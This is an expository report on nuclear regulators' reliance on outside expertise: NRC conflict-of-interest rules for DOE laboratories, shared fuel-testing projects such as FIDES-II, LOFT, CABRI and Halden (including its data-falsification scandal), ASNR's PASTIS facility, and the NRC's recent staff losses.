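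In 2005 Congress made an exception for DOE, according to the amendment notes in Justia's *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* (2017). The new paragraph, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2210a*, lets the NRC use DOE or the operator of a DOE facility even when the conflict cannot be mitigated, if the NRC has "adequate justification". A DOE laboratory can therefore get work when a private company could not. The NRC's directive limits this power to "extraordinary circumstances" in which the expertise does not exist elsewhere, but the statutory paragraph does not include that limit.

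### One task put to the test

In the 1990s DOE applied to the NRC for a licence to build a store in Idaho for fuel debris from the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. NRC staff asked Pacific Northwest Laboratory, which the company Battelle ran for DOE, to help review the application.

The laboratory sent its disclosure on 27 January 1997. It had not worked directly on the store, but its staff supported several other DOE projects on dry storage of spent fuel. It also belonged to a DOE working group that identified technical problems with storing DOE's own fuel.

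This raised two doubts about the laboratory's impartiality. It might have to judge technical solutions it had helped DOE develop, and DOE had general control over it because Battelle's contract let DOE approve all work for outside clients. The 1974 act gave the NRC special access to the laboratories, but DOE, the applicant, would still have approved and monitored the review of its own application. DOE could also have given the laboratory conflicting work at any time.

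Sending the review to another DOE laboratory would not have solved this, because DOE controlled the others too. A waiver would have failed the second condition, since the NRC had its own research centre, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, that could do the review. The NRC gave the review to the centre.

NRC staff also asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to help prepare an environmental study of the store, and that request ended the same way. Oak Ridge replied that the people it would assign had no direct connection with the Idaho site. But subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin ran both the laboratory and the site, and the NRC's rules treat related companies as one contractor. Some Oak Ridge staff had also reviewed DOE's broader environmental study of spent fuel, which Oak Ridge would have had to assess for the NRC.

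Nobody had accused either laboratory of biased work. Section 170A deals with an adviser's conflicts of interest before the adviser has produced any results. This is sensible because a slightly favourable choice of input is hard to detect afterwards. But Callan reported that dealing with such conflicts one by one had delayed the start of the work.

### A centre that works for the NRC

The NRC had this alternative because of an earlier conflict with DOE. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, DOE was to apply for a licence for a high-level waste repository, and the NRC was to decide on the application. The NRC expected preparation and licensing to take 20 to 25 years.

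DOE controlled the national laboratories and was paying the best qualified of them for repository work, so the NRC could not use them. It looked at commercial contractors instead, but the qualified ones also had conflicts. DOE's waste programme offered larger contracts than the NRC's, and the NRC's contractors were competing for and winning them. The NRC also thought that a licensing board, the panel that would hear objections to the repository, would probably judge conflicts of interest strictly.

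The commissioners therefore approved a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run research body that works under long-term government sponsorship and accepts limits on its other clients. *Road to NRC's Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses* calls the process "long and arduous". In 1987 the NRC gave the contract to Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit in Texas.

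The centre's charter at first restricted it to high-level waste work for the NRC. According to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's federally funded research and development center*, its FFRDC status was also meant to provide continuity beyond the five-year limit on private-sector contracts. The important safeguard against conflicts is the NRC's control over what other work the centre may accept. FFRDC status alone is not enough, since DOE has FFRDCs of its own.

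Callan wrote that the centre had attracted top graduates and, later, leading experts. This is the sponsor's own assessment, but the centre has lasted. The repository planned for Yucca Mountain in Nevada has never opened, and Southwest Research Institute's *Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses (CNWRA)* says the centre now supports the NRC on a wider range of subjects. The Institute's brochure *Support Services for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes CNWRA as the only such centre the NRC sponsors.

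### Four options and their costs

In late 1997 DOE and the NRC agreed on a pilot programme in which the NRC would simulate regulating six to ten DOE facilities over two years. Callan's paper, SECY-98-003, explained why conflicts like the one over the Idaho store would multiply if the NRC later became DOE's regulator.

According to the paper, DOE can control all work at its laboratories, including work for the NRC, so no DOE laboratory could review a DOE application. The paper also argued that an organization subject to a set of NRC rules may not help the NRC interpret or apply them to others without a waiver. For example, if DOE's research reactors came under the NRC's rules for such reactors, a DOE laboratory could no longer advise the NRC on how those rules apply to a university's reactor, because any interpretation it suggested might later bind DOE. Laboratories could still train NRC staff,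 run examinations for reactor operators and collect data without analysing them.

Callan set out four ways to keep enough experts available.

| Option | Main advantage | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Use the existing waivers | Keeps the laboratories' experts and facilities without any new law | Frequent waivers could damage the NRC's credibility and take up managers' time; some cases would not qualify |
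| Ask Congress to redefine conflict of interest | Gives the NRC more freedom to use the laboratories | Congress might see no need; a looser definition could weaken the NRC's independence |
| Create another NRC research centre or expand the existing one | Almost eliminates conflicts, because the NRC controls the centre's other work | Takes years and a long-term financial commitment; rarely needed specialists are hard to keep busy; new facilities are expensive |
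| Put a DOE laboratory's work entirely under NRC control | Avoids conflicts and keeps skilled staff | DOE might refuse to give up control; the law might have to change; one site could not easily cover every subject |

The NRC's greatest obstacle to leaving the laboratories was its need for their facilities. The NRC used shielded hot cells at two of them and shared the running costs with DOE programmes. Callan put the cost of replacing some unique facilities at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using a private hot cell might not have removed the conflict of interest, because its operator would need an NRC licence.

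The staff concluded that a dedicated centre was the best solution while the NRC licensed only a few DOE facilities. They thought the law would probably have to change if the NRC took on many more.

A year later they preferred waivers. Travers (1999), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, reported on a search for alternatives to DOE laboratories in 28 technical areas where the laboratories might have conflicts. The NRC received 215 statements from 72 companies and universities describing what they could do. It found alternatives in 24 areas, but none in digital control systems, fire protection, radiation damage or fuel behaviour. The question about old fuel pellets in the pipe-break example falls under fuel behaviour.

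In 23 of the 24 areas, at least some of the suitable companies and universities also had potential conflicts, and in seven areas all of them did. That left 17 of the 28 areas with at least one suitable source for which the staff had identified no conflict. In one branch of criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions, every company that replied could do the work but had a significant potential conflict because it had worked so much at DOE's nuclear facilities. Travers noted that a closer look at a particular job might show that a potential conflict was not real or could be avoided.

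These results are the best defence of using the laboratories. Experts in a small field have usually worked for somebody in it, so excluding the laboratories would often have meant using another adviser that also had a conflict of interest, but had less experience and no hot cell (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material).

The commissioners unanimously approved the waiver approach in April 1999, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Commissioner Dicus worried that frequent waivers would make the NRC appear to hold DOE to a lower standard. She wanted the staff to propose a change in the law if the number of waivers rose noticeably, and commissioners Diaz and Merrifield agreed. The exception Congress made in 2005 gave the NRC some of the flexibility the three commissioners had in mind, but it also put into law the different treatment of DOE that Dicus had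 feared.

### What the auditors found

In 2010 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported on how the agency managed its agreements with DOE laboratories. The auditors examined the files for a random sample of 37 of the 186 active agreements. The NRC had addressed possible conflicts of interest in 35 of them. One of the other two files had no answer from the laboratory to the question about conflicts, and the other was missing the laboratory's proposal.

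Six of the 37 files showed a potential conflict. The NRC had resolved three of these conflicts and granted waivers for the other three. If the sample was typical, about 15 of the 186 agreements had waivers (3 ÷ 37 × 186), though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. That would be a small number, but more than one would expect given that waivers are meant for extraordinary circumstances.

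The auditors checked whether officials took the steps required by section 170A and concluded that the NRC complied. This check cannot show whether the advice was impartial.

The auditors found much bigger problems with the NRC's reasons for choosing laboratories. Of 38 justifications for using one, 20 were weak or inadequate, and 32 of the 37 files contained no evidence that anyone had seriously considered using a private company. One justification relied on a laboratory's equipment for examining radioactive metal, but private firms had such equipment too. The auditors described 18 kinds of supposedly unique laboratory work to executives of a private research organization, who said their organization could do 12 of them. The auditors acknowledged that this did not prove the organization could do the work.

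A conflict-of-interest waiver also depends on a claim that nobody else can do the work. An official who has not looked for alternatives may sincerely but wrongly believe this. The NRC signed nearly 80 per cent of the agreements without independent review, because only those worth more than $1 million required it.

The NRC's management accepted the findings, and the agency's 2017 directive requires the market research and outside approval that the auditors recommended. When an office wants a waiver and there is any doubt about alternatives, the NRC must publicly invite other organizations to come forward.

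The auditors also found that the NRC did not receive audits of the laboratories' costs, because its 1998 memorandum with DOE did not provide for this. Eight such audits had listed about $11 million in questioned costs, an unknown share of which was for NRC work. The auditors recommended updating the memorandum, but in 2017 the directive still relied on the 1998 version.

### Laboratories that help reactor developers

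The laboratories have worked for industry for some time. Callan reported that a mandate from Congress to transfer government technology to companies had given the laboratories competing priorities. The industry's research institute, EPRI, had recently asked Oak Ridge to calculate how neutrons travel, although the laboratories had previously rejected similar requests from industry. Oak Ridge also maintains SCALE, the code the NRC uses to check such calculations, so a mistake by Oak Ridge could affect both the industry's calculation and the NRC's check.

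The NRC's directive gives examples of "impaired objectivity", the kind of conflict the NRC considers hardest to remove. In one, the NRC asks a laboratory to review part of a reactor design for which the laboratory has sought approval. In another, a laboratory analyses for the NRC the danger of sodium fires in fast reactors while also working on design improvements to reduce those fires.

Such cases may become more common. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders to speed up nuclear plant construction, and DOE had to create a way for advanced reactor companies to test their designs, according to a ProPublica investigation carried by Grist. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that startups benefit most from a DOE programme to build test reactors.

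Suppose a DOE laboratory hosts a company's test reactor and helps measure how its fuel behaves. The company then applies to the NRC for a licence to sell electricity from the same design, and the NRC needs someone to assess the fuel. The laboratory would have to disclose its work, and the NRC would normally choose someone else. A second DOE laboratory could be a better choice than in the Idaho case, because the applicant is the company rather than DOE. But DOE would still control that laboratory and have a public stake in the reactor's success.

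In 1998, NRC staff under Callan saw little conflict in DOE laboratories reviewing commercial applications, as long as DOE had no organizational relationship with the company. A startup in DOE's test programme arguably has such a relationship. The NRC could treat any DOE laboratory's review of that startup's application as a possible conflict, even if the laboratory itself has never dealt with the company.

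There is a good argument for letting the first laboratory take some part, because its staff may have seen the fuel crack or swell in ways that the application describes only briefly. If the fuel is unusual, the country may have no other team with experience of it. The NRC could ask the laboratory for its measurements and give the assessment to someone else. This would fit Callan's distinction between collecting data and analysing them, though whoever makes the measurements also chooses what to measure.

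### DOE's part in the NRC's reform

Section 170A governs advice the NRC buys. Its implementing rules apply to contractors and bidders, so they do not cover DOE officials who help direct the NRC.

Camacho reports that such officials now sit on a board that steers the NRC's reform. The NRC is completely revising its regulations, reorganizing to speed up licensing and setting 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. Two people familiar with the agency said the board's members included Seth Cohen, a senior DOE lawyer, the NRC's general counsel, who had come from DOE, and the NRC's top staff manager. The board advises staff and proposes changes to the rules. Cohen needs no waiver to help rewrite a rule that also binds DOE, although a DOE laboratory may need one to help the NRC interpret it.

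At a meeting at Idaho National Laboratory in summer 2025, Cohen told DOE staff to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. Cohen did not respond to ProPublica's requests for comment. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that Cohen had said the NRC would more or less "rubber-stamp" designs that DOE or the Department of Defense had tested. Wright said he had objected. Another person familiar with that discussion told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen was proposing that the agencies review designs at the same time.

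Three serving officials, speaking anonymously, also told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. Their claim is difficult to check, but Cohen's remark in Idaho is consistent with it. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, said the agency was no longer independent.

The administration's defenders answer that the NRC had become too slow and that elected leaders should be able to change it. The White House says excessive regulation has stifled nuclear power for decades, and Trump wants independent agencies under presidential authority. DOE told ProPublica it was committed to the highest safety standards. The commissioners still have the formal power to decide, and two DOE officials said DOE's main representative at the NRC, Adam Blake, had not told the commissioners how to vote on any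 specific matter.

Elected leaders can legitimately ask for faster reviews, and the NRC could meet a deadline without giving DOE a seat on the board. The 1974 act separated promotion from regulation so that the people promoting reactors would not also decide how reactors are checked. DOE could have influence without Blake telling commissioners how to vote, because a board that proposes new rules can affect every later application.

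Cooperation on individual designs is easier to defend. In January 2026, NRC staff issued guidance that lets them observe a developer's work with DOE or the Department of Defense, ask questions and comment on safety before the company applies for a commercial licence. The two departments keep sole authority to approve reactors for their own purposes, and the NRC remains responsible for commercial ones. Early access could help reviewers find problems while they are still cheap to fix, and it lets the NRC observe tests whose results it may later have to rely on.

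Stephen Burns, another former NRC chairman, welcomed the guidance. He said the real test would come when the NRC had to judge a commercial design that DOE or the military had already approved.

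## Who should run the tests? Shared and regulator-owned facilities

A regulator that relies on another agency's tests, as the NRC may have to do with DOE's, needs to know how that agency chose and ran them. It needs to know the same about experiments that nuclear companies help to pay for. Few regulators can afford the research reactor, hot cells and permanent crew needed to test irradiated fuel, so many share facilities with the industry they regulate. These regulators can argue that a hot fuel pellet behaves the same way no matter who pays for the test, but critics fear that funders will influence which pellets the laboratory tests and under what conditions.

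Regulators have taken this objection seriously. When the NRC sought more research partners in the 1990s, its staff had instructions to consider independence and public perception first, according to NRC (1997). The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), the OECD body that organizes nuclear cooperation among its member countries, later published a guide for research managers, *Regulator and Industry Co-operation on Nuclear Safety Research*. It covers the advantages and drawbacks of working together and how regulators can stay independent. One common answer is for regulators and industry to share the data but interpret them separately.

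### How a joint project works

In an NEA joint project, organizations from several countries share the cost and the data of a set of experiments. The NEA counts more than 30 such projects since 1958. Its current framework for fuel and materials tests, FIDES-II, took effect in October 2022 and runs until March 2027. Its 28 members come from 14 countries and the European Commission, and include regulators, support organizations, research institutes, power companies and fuel manufacturers.

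NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* sets out how members choose the tests. Members with a special interest in an experiment form a core group, write a proposal and contribute extra money, staff time or materials. A technical advisory group reviews the proposal. The governing board, on which every member has one representative, then decides whether to fund it, by consensus if possible. If a member objects, the proposal still passes with the approval of members that provide at least two-thirds of the funds.

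The agreement lists what each member pays over the two three-year periods. The table sorts these payments by type of member.

| Members | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and their support organizations, including the NRC, Japan's NRA, GRS and IRSN | €9.2 million | 34.0% |
| Power companies, manufacturers and industry research institutes | €9.3 million | 34.3% |
| Other research bodies and government departments | €8.6 million | 31.8% |

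A group that pays more than a third of the total can block a proposal. If each group voted together, the regulators' side would have just enough votes to block an experiment, and industry could block one too. Neither could get one approved over the other's opposition, even with the support of every research body. The regulators' share includes €1.24 million that the Swiss regulator pays jointly with a research institute. Without that money, their share would fall to 29 per cent and they could no longer block an experiment on their own.

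The critics are right that money buys influence, but regulators also fund this project. The NRC, the largest contributor, pays €3.8 million for access to a programme that costs seven times as much.

The core groups have a subtler influence because they decide what to propose. One set of FIDES-II tests on loss-of-coolant accidents aims to "support burnup extension needs". Burnup extension means keeping fuel in reactors for longer, which power companies want to do because it saves them money. A regulator needs the same data to decide whether to let them, but it might have started with a different question if it had planned the tests alone.

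The core group also owns the results of its tests. Other members may use them only for internal research and development, so it is unclear whether a regulator outside the core group could cite them in a licensing decision. During a restricted period, members need the board's approval to publish results or pass them to most outsiders, so someone who wants to challenge a licence could wait years to see the measurements behind it. The period ends in October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect, unless the board sets another date. The NEA will then provide the data to its member countries on request.

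### Predicting a test before seeing the result

Shared data also let regulators compare their computer codes with industry's. In a blind benchmark, the organizers give each team the test rig's design, the starting temperatures and pressures, and the order of events, but withhold the measurements until the teams have submitted their calculations.

The secrecy matters because a code has many settings that a team could adjust to match a known result. Suppose the cladding in a test reaches 900 °C, and two teams have predicted 960 °C and 1,010 °C. Once they know the result, one team can match it by assuming that the pellets held less heat at the start, and the other by assuming that steam carried heat away faster. But the two codes' predictions may differ again for a full-sized reactor. Only the blind predictions show how far off each team was before it knew the result.

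Analysts made such predictions for tests at the Power Burst Facility, a research reactor in Idaho. They calculated the behaviour of the cooling water well but overestimated the cladding temperature. In their calculations, a film of steam separated the rods from the liquid water earlier than in the experiment.

Open benchmarks, in which the teams already know the result, are still useful for checking estimates of uncertainty. Between 2004 and 2010, IRSN, the CEA and universities in Pisa and Barcelona led the phases of an exercise on a pipe-break test from the LOFT reactor. The teams first presented their methods for estimating uncertainty, then reanalysed the test, and finally applied the methods to a full-sized plant. Such an exercise can show whether a team's stated margin of error is wide enough to include the measured temperature.

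### LOFT: a reactor built to lose its coolant

LOFT (Loss of Fluid Test) was DOE's small pressurized-water reactor in Idaho, where engineers simulated broken pipes and other failures. The NRC ran 36 experiments there between 1976 and 1982, according to *An account of the OECD LOFT Project*.

Two of the tests simulated the large pipe break that the report's first example describes. In *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, Leach and Linebarger found that water briefly rewetted the fuel rods across the whole core six to eight seconds into the accident. This removed about 40 per cent of the heat stored in the fuel and kept the rods from getting hotter. The codes had predicted higher temperatures than the instruments recorded. In the large-break tests, cladding temperatures stayed well below the licensing limit. Leach and Linebarger thought the same rewetting was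 likely in a commercial reactor.

This was good news for the industry, but it depended partly on how the experimenters had measured the temperature. They had fixed thermocouples to the outside of the rods, and these sensors might have helped to cool the surface. Tests on electrically heated rods suggested that the sensors did not affect when the steam film formed, but preliminary results from the Power Burst Facility suggested that they might delay it. If so, the rods in a power plant, which have no such sensors, could get hotter than those in LOFT. Regulators who received only a table of temperatures would have had no reason to ask about this.

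The NRC later let applicants replace deliberately pessimistic calculations with realistic ones if they accounted for the uncertainty. The 59 runs in the pipe-break example are one way to account for it. LOFT helped make this change possible by giving code developers measurements from a real nuclear core.

When the NRC's programme ended, DOE proposed an international one and helped manage it, according to a second version of *An account of the OECD LOFT Project*. Ten countries took part from 1983 to 1989 and spent about $100 million on eight experiments. Six tested the cooling of undamaged fuel. The last two deliberately damaged the fuel to study the release of radioactive material.

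Sharing the cost kept LOFT open for seven more years. According to NEA's *Loss-of-fluid Test (LOFT) Project*, the participants agreed that its facilities were irreplaceable, but the project failed to find a way to keep them. The data remain available to organizations in NEA member countries, but a regulator with a new question about a reactor core losing its coolant can no longer order an experiment at LOFT.

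### CABRI: old fuel and short pulses

The CABRI reactor at Cadarache in southern France tests how fuel behaves in a sudden surge of power, for example after a control rod shoots out of the core. The pellets heat up and expand within milliseconds and press against the metal cladding, which may split if corrosion has made it brittle.

In the 1990s, some heavily irradiated rods failed in CABRI at much lower energies than regulators had assumed. The NRC and other regulators later adopted stricter limits for such fuel. But the tests did not closely reproduce an accident in a power reactor. According to the FIDES-II agreement, most tests of high-burnup fuel in CABRI and a similar Japanese reactor used badly corroded cladding and pulses of 5 to 30 milliseconds, while a pulse in a commercial reactor would more likely last 30 to 80 milliseconds. Short pulses and heavy corrosion both make a rod more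 likely to split, so the danger for newer fuel is probably lower than the results imply.

Here the members can share the data and still draw their own conclusions. A manufacturer might argue that the old failures hardly apply to its modern cladding, while a regulator might keep the stricter limit until someone tests that cladding with a longer pulse.

FIDES-II is paying for such tests at Idaho National Laboratory. The core group consists of DOE, the NRC, IRSN, JAEA and the fuel manufacturer Westinghouse, which provides irradiated fuel. One of the group's aims is to "quantify the additional margin provided by modern cladding alloys". This wording assumes that the alloys provide some additional margin. The assumption is reasonable, but it is also what a manufacturer would hope to find, and the regulators in the group should make sure the tests could prove it wrong.

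CABRI also puts France's regulator in an awkward position. The CEA operates the reactor and ASNR oversees it, so ASNR's inspectors may have to make demands on a facility that its own researchers want to use. The reactor's future also seems uncertain. According to ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024*, the authority was waiting for the CEA to explain its plans for the reactor after the current test programme.

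### Halden: one reactor, two kinds of customer

The first NEA joint project began in 1958 at the Halden reactor in Norway, which belonged to the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE). Sixty years of tests there helped explain how fuel ages. For example, they showed that old pellets conduct heat less well, an effect that the applicant in the pipe-break example had ignored. The NRC later warned companies that some older codes left it out.

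Other Halden experiments simulated a loss of coolant and showed that old pellets can break into small pieces, slide down inside the swollen cladding and escape if it bursts. Analysts have used the data extensively to check fuel codes, including in several international benchmarks, according to NEA (2019). IFE's board closed the reactor in June 2018 for technical and financial reasons.

A year later, employees told IFE that someone had manipulated results. The suspect tests were done under private contracts, each for a single customer, and not for the joint project. IFE hired the investigation firm Kvamme Associates, which interviewed about 60 people. Kvamme Associates (2020), in *Summary report of findings*, concluded that people at Halden had altered data or test designs and hidden this from customers and colleagues. They typically did so when a test had missed its specifications or risked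 costly delays. The evidence suggested that one person was instrumental.

Most of the confirmed problems concerned temperatures. The investigators had looked into claims that someone had added hidden calculations to the step that turns raw signals into temperature readings. In another suspected case, a customer wanted to know what happens when water enters a fuel rod through a tiny crack. IFE was supposed to place valves within 50 millimetres of the fuel, but the first set failed after a few weeks. For the next test, staff used ordinary valves about 16 metres away, so the water could not enter the rod as it would through a real crack. Sources said staff had made two sets of drawings, one of which showed the customer the design it had ordered.

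An official at the Norwegian regulator, DSA, called the affair "planned, manipulated and well hidden" (Bellona, 2020). In another article, Bellona, an environmental organization, joined several politicians in demanding a broader investigation. At that point, IFE thought as many as seven customers might have received false data.

IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* gives a lower final count of five projects for four customers between 1995 and 2003. DSA found six breaches, including a weak safety culture and changes to tests without adequate safety assessments. Three of the four customers said the false data had not affected safety at foreign plants, and the fourth neither confirmed nor denied this. The police unit for economic crime later rejected complaints from both IFE and DSA, according to IFE's *Økokrim dismisses formal complaint*.

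The investigators found no sign of misconduct in the joint project, although it used the same reactor. One possible reason is that its results went to many organizations, whose analysts could check them against their own predictions, while a single customer had less to compare its results with. But the experts checked only a sample of the joint project's tests, and IFE itself had commissioned the investigation, though DSA supervised it and judged it appropriate.

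Interpreting data separately does not protect against this kind of fraud, as the Hamaoka case in Japan also suggests. Investigators could reconstruct the true results only because nobody had tampered with the reactor's common file of raw data. A regulator that joins a test therefore needs the raw signals and the method used to convert them, as well as the finished report.

The NEA set up FIDES and its successor to preserve the ability to test fuel as research reactors closed. Both spread the work over several sites, including reactors in Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States. Two planned experiments, one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one at Petten in the Netherlands, would test some of the same kinds of steel, so members could compare results from two separate teams. However, the agreement offers all data "as is", with no guarantee of accuracy, and members rely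 on them at their own risk. As of the version that the board updated in 2024, members were still discussing how to preserve data and assure their quality.

### A laboratory of the regulator's own

In November 2026, ASNR opened its own installation, PASTIS, at Cadarache. ASNR will use it to study passive safety systems, which cool a reactor after an accident through natural processes such as convection, without pumps. Developers plan to use these systems in many small modular reactors.

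These systems are hard to assess because the forces that drive them are weak. Water circulates by itself only because the water on the cold side of the loop is denser than the water on the hot side. With a density difference of 50 kilograms per cubic metre and a height of 10 metres, the driving pressure is 50 × 9.8 × 10, or about 4,900 pascals, a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. The flow is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of this pressure to the resistance of the pipes. If the resistance is 20 per cent higher than the designer assumed, the flow falls by about 9 per cent (1 − 1/√1.2). Slower water gets hotter, which restores some of the flow, but a pump would have far more force in reserve.

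One of the two PASTIS rigs, a loop called ALCINA, measures such pressure losses with and without a pump. The other, KoKoMo, is an enclosure for studying how steam condenses on a cold wall, as it would inside a small reactor standing in a pool. According to World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026), ASNR chose general experiments because companies have not yet settled their designs. ASNR can therefore look for weaknesses before an applicant submits a safety case, and it does not need two-thirds of a governing board to agree.

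PASTIS still has ties to industry. ASNR is working with EDF's researchers and will use the results to improve CATHARE, a code that EDF also uses. According to ASNR's *PASTIS project*, part of the funding comes from France 2030, a state investment programme. World Nuclear News puts this contribution at €9 million. The programme also supports companies developing small reactors. ASNR will also have to keep the rigs running while its research budget is under pressure.

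Regulators cannot own every kind of test facility because of the cost. PASTIS cost less than a single OECD experiment at LOFT did in the 1980s, even before adjusting for inflation, but it has no nuclear fuel, so it can test how water and steam carry heat away but not how an old fuel pellet breaks up.

### Sharing data but not conclusions

The NRC's 2021 *Memorandum of Understanding* with the industry institute EPRI formalises the compromise. The two may share costs, run experiments together and check each other's data, but they "shall not jointly interpret the results". The NRC must work out by itself what the data mean for its rules. Most of the detailed programmes under the agreement were due to expire on 30 September 2026.

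This rule is sensible, but it applies too late. Under the same agreement, NRC staff intend to join expert panels sponsored by EPRI, and EPRI staff to join the NRC's, to decide which measures best describe how new types of fuel perform. They also planned to discuss which accidents to study. If such a panel chose peak cladding temperature and left out how much fuel escapes when the cladding bursts, the NRC could analyse every result with complete independence and still miss the danger that the Halden tests revealed.

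The public also sees little of the process. Meetings on joint research are generally closed if they involve company secrets or unverified data, and neither side may publish results before the final report without the other's consent. There are good reasons for these restrictions, since early data are often wrong, but outsiders have to trust that NRC staff objected to any weak test plan.

For most fuel research, sharing is still the better choice, because most regulators would otherwise have no data. Regulators can make sharing safer by joining the core groups that write the proposals, insisting on the raw data, and recording their own reasons for accepting a test plan. They can also buy a few separate tests as a check. In 2011 and 2012, the NRC paid the Swedish company Studsvik to heat six pieces of used fuel rod outside a reactor to simulate a loss of coolant, the kind of accident Halden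 was also studying. If two laboratories with different equipment both see fuel break up, the cause is unlikely to be a faulty valve or a dishonest employee at one of them. But the rods were a Westinghouse design, so the NRC presumably still needed industry's help to get them.

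## How much must a regulator be able to judge for itself?

The NRC and EPRI may share data as long as each interprets them separately, but this rule is of little use unless the NRC employs people who can interpret a fuel test. Such staff make the NRC what the IAEA's guides call an "intelligent customer" of outside experts. If a regulator cannot frame the question or spot a weak answer, someone else in practice decides whether it grants the licence.

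Suppose the regulator's staff in the pipe-break example did not know that old fuel pellets conduct heat poorly, and asked the experts only to check the applicant's calculation. The experts would run their own code with the applicant's inputs, get 2,110 °F and report that this is below the 2,200 °F limit. The regulator would then license a plant that fails the test, even though the experts had done what it asked.

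Or suppose the staff do ask about old pellets, and the experts report 2,190 °F, using measurements on fuel that had spent only two years in a reactor. An engineer at the regulator can discover that the tested fuel was too new by asking how old it was. Asking that question takes much less expertise than running the code, so an intelligent customer can be smaller than the organization that advises it. But people who only read other people's reports tend to lose the knowledge needed to ask such questions. In Japan before 2012, officials at the regulator were sometimes unable to question a calculation from JNES, their expert organization.

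### Britain's ONR and Finland's STUK

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has roughly 700 staff, including specialists in each of the main technical subjects, from metallurgy to control software. They read samples of a safety case, concentrating on the claims that matter most, and hire contractors for detailed reviews and independent calculations. ONR's own inspectors then decide whether the safety case is adequate.

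Finland's regulator, STUK, has about half as many people, some of whom work on radiation in hospitals and the environment. It gets much of its research and independent analysis from VTT, a state-owned research centre with more than 2,000 staff, only some of whom work on nuclear power. VTT has hot cells and computer codes that STUK would struggle to maintain. The nuclear companies pay into a state fund that finances national safety research, so VTT's specialists have work between licence applications.

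VTT also works for power companies. It developed Apros, one of its main plant simulation codes, with Fortum, which owns the Loviisa plant. A country with five reactors can hardly support two separate groups of specialists, so STUK has to recognize when VTT and a licensee might be making the same mistake.

A 2009 dispute over the EPR, the reactor type then under construction at Flamanville and Olkiluoto in Finland, suggests that both arrangements can work. That November, STUK, ASN and ONR's predecessor issued a joint statement objecting to the reactor's control systems. The safety system is supposed to take over if the ordinary control system fails, but the designers had linked the two so closely that one fault might affect both. STUK was able to see this problem as well as its larger British counterpart could. The regulators made the companies improve the design.

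ONR depends less on any one supplier, but has to recruit and keep a specialist in every important subject. STUK can draw on a whole team at VTT when it needs one, as long as its own staff know what to ask. The number of staff per reactor is a poor measure of which approach is more demanding, because ONR also regulates the Sellafield waste site and parts of the defence programme.

### How many people the NRC has lost

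The NRC is much larger than either, but it has recently lost a lot of staff. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of the loss came from voluntary retirements. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that plays down the danger, quotes the GAO's exact totals, which fell 16 per cent from 2,957 to 2,477.

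Other counts cover different periods. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, counted departures in 2025. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell gave senators his own figures in May 2026, as FedScoop reported in *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The NRC's figures for the 2025 fiscal year apparently leave out temporary staff.

| Period | Left | Joined | Source |
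|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 290 | 117 | NRC |
| January to December 2025 | More than 400 | 63 | Nuclear Innovation Alliance |
| 16 months to May 2026 | 510 | 59 | Crowell, in FedScoop |
| July 2024 to June 2026 | About 740 | 270 | GAO, quoted by Freedom Bunker |

According to Freedom Bunker, the NRC dismissed only four people, and nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned. The agency loses the same knowledge whether an engineer retires or is dismissed, though these figures are a reason not to call the departures a purge. Crowell said the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows.

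The rate at which staff leave affects how many subjects a regulator can judge for itself. GAO reportedly found that 12.4 per cent of staff left in the 2025 financial year, up from 7.6 per cent the year before. Suppose a regulator has two specialists in each of the 30 subjects it needs to judge. At the higher rate, each specialist has a 23 per cent chance of leaving within two years (1 − 0.876²), and the chance that both specialists in a subject leave is about 5 per cent (0.23²). Without replacements, the regulator would expect to lose all its expertise in one or two subjects, compared with fewer than one at the lower rate. With only one specialist in each subject, the higher rate would leave about seven subjects uncovered.

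A federal freeze prevented most of the hiring that could have made up for some of these losses. In June 2025, NRC staff told the commissioners that each exception to the freeze had to be critical to the agency's mission and needed senior approval. By spring 2026, more people were joining than leaving, according to Freedom Bunker. Even before the freeze, the NRC had difficulty hiring and keeping people to license new reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023).

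In July 2024 Congress gave the NRC powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. According to GAO's 2026 report, the agency used only the bonuses in the next two years, paying 18 people a total of $335,000. Before using the other powers, NRC officials wanted to finish a workforce planning tool that would identify which skills the agency lacked. They have postponed the tool several times, most recently to the last quarter of 2026. Well-funded reactor companies are competing for the same people. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said these companies were hiring its staff and paying them far more than the government could.

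The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut another 196 full-time posts, or 7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 2,800 to about 2,600. That is still more than the number of people the NRC employed in June 2026. If the two counts are comparable, the NRC could make the cut without losing more staff, but it could replace far fewer of the people it has lost.

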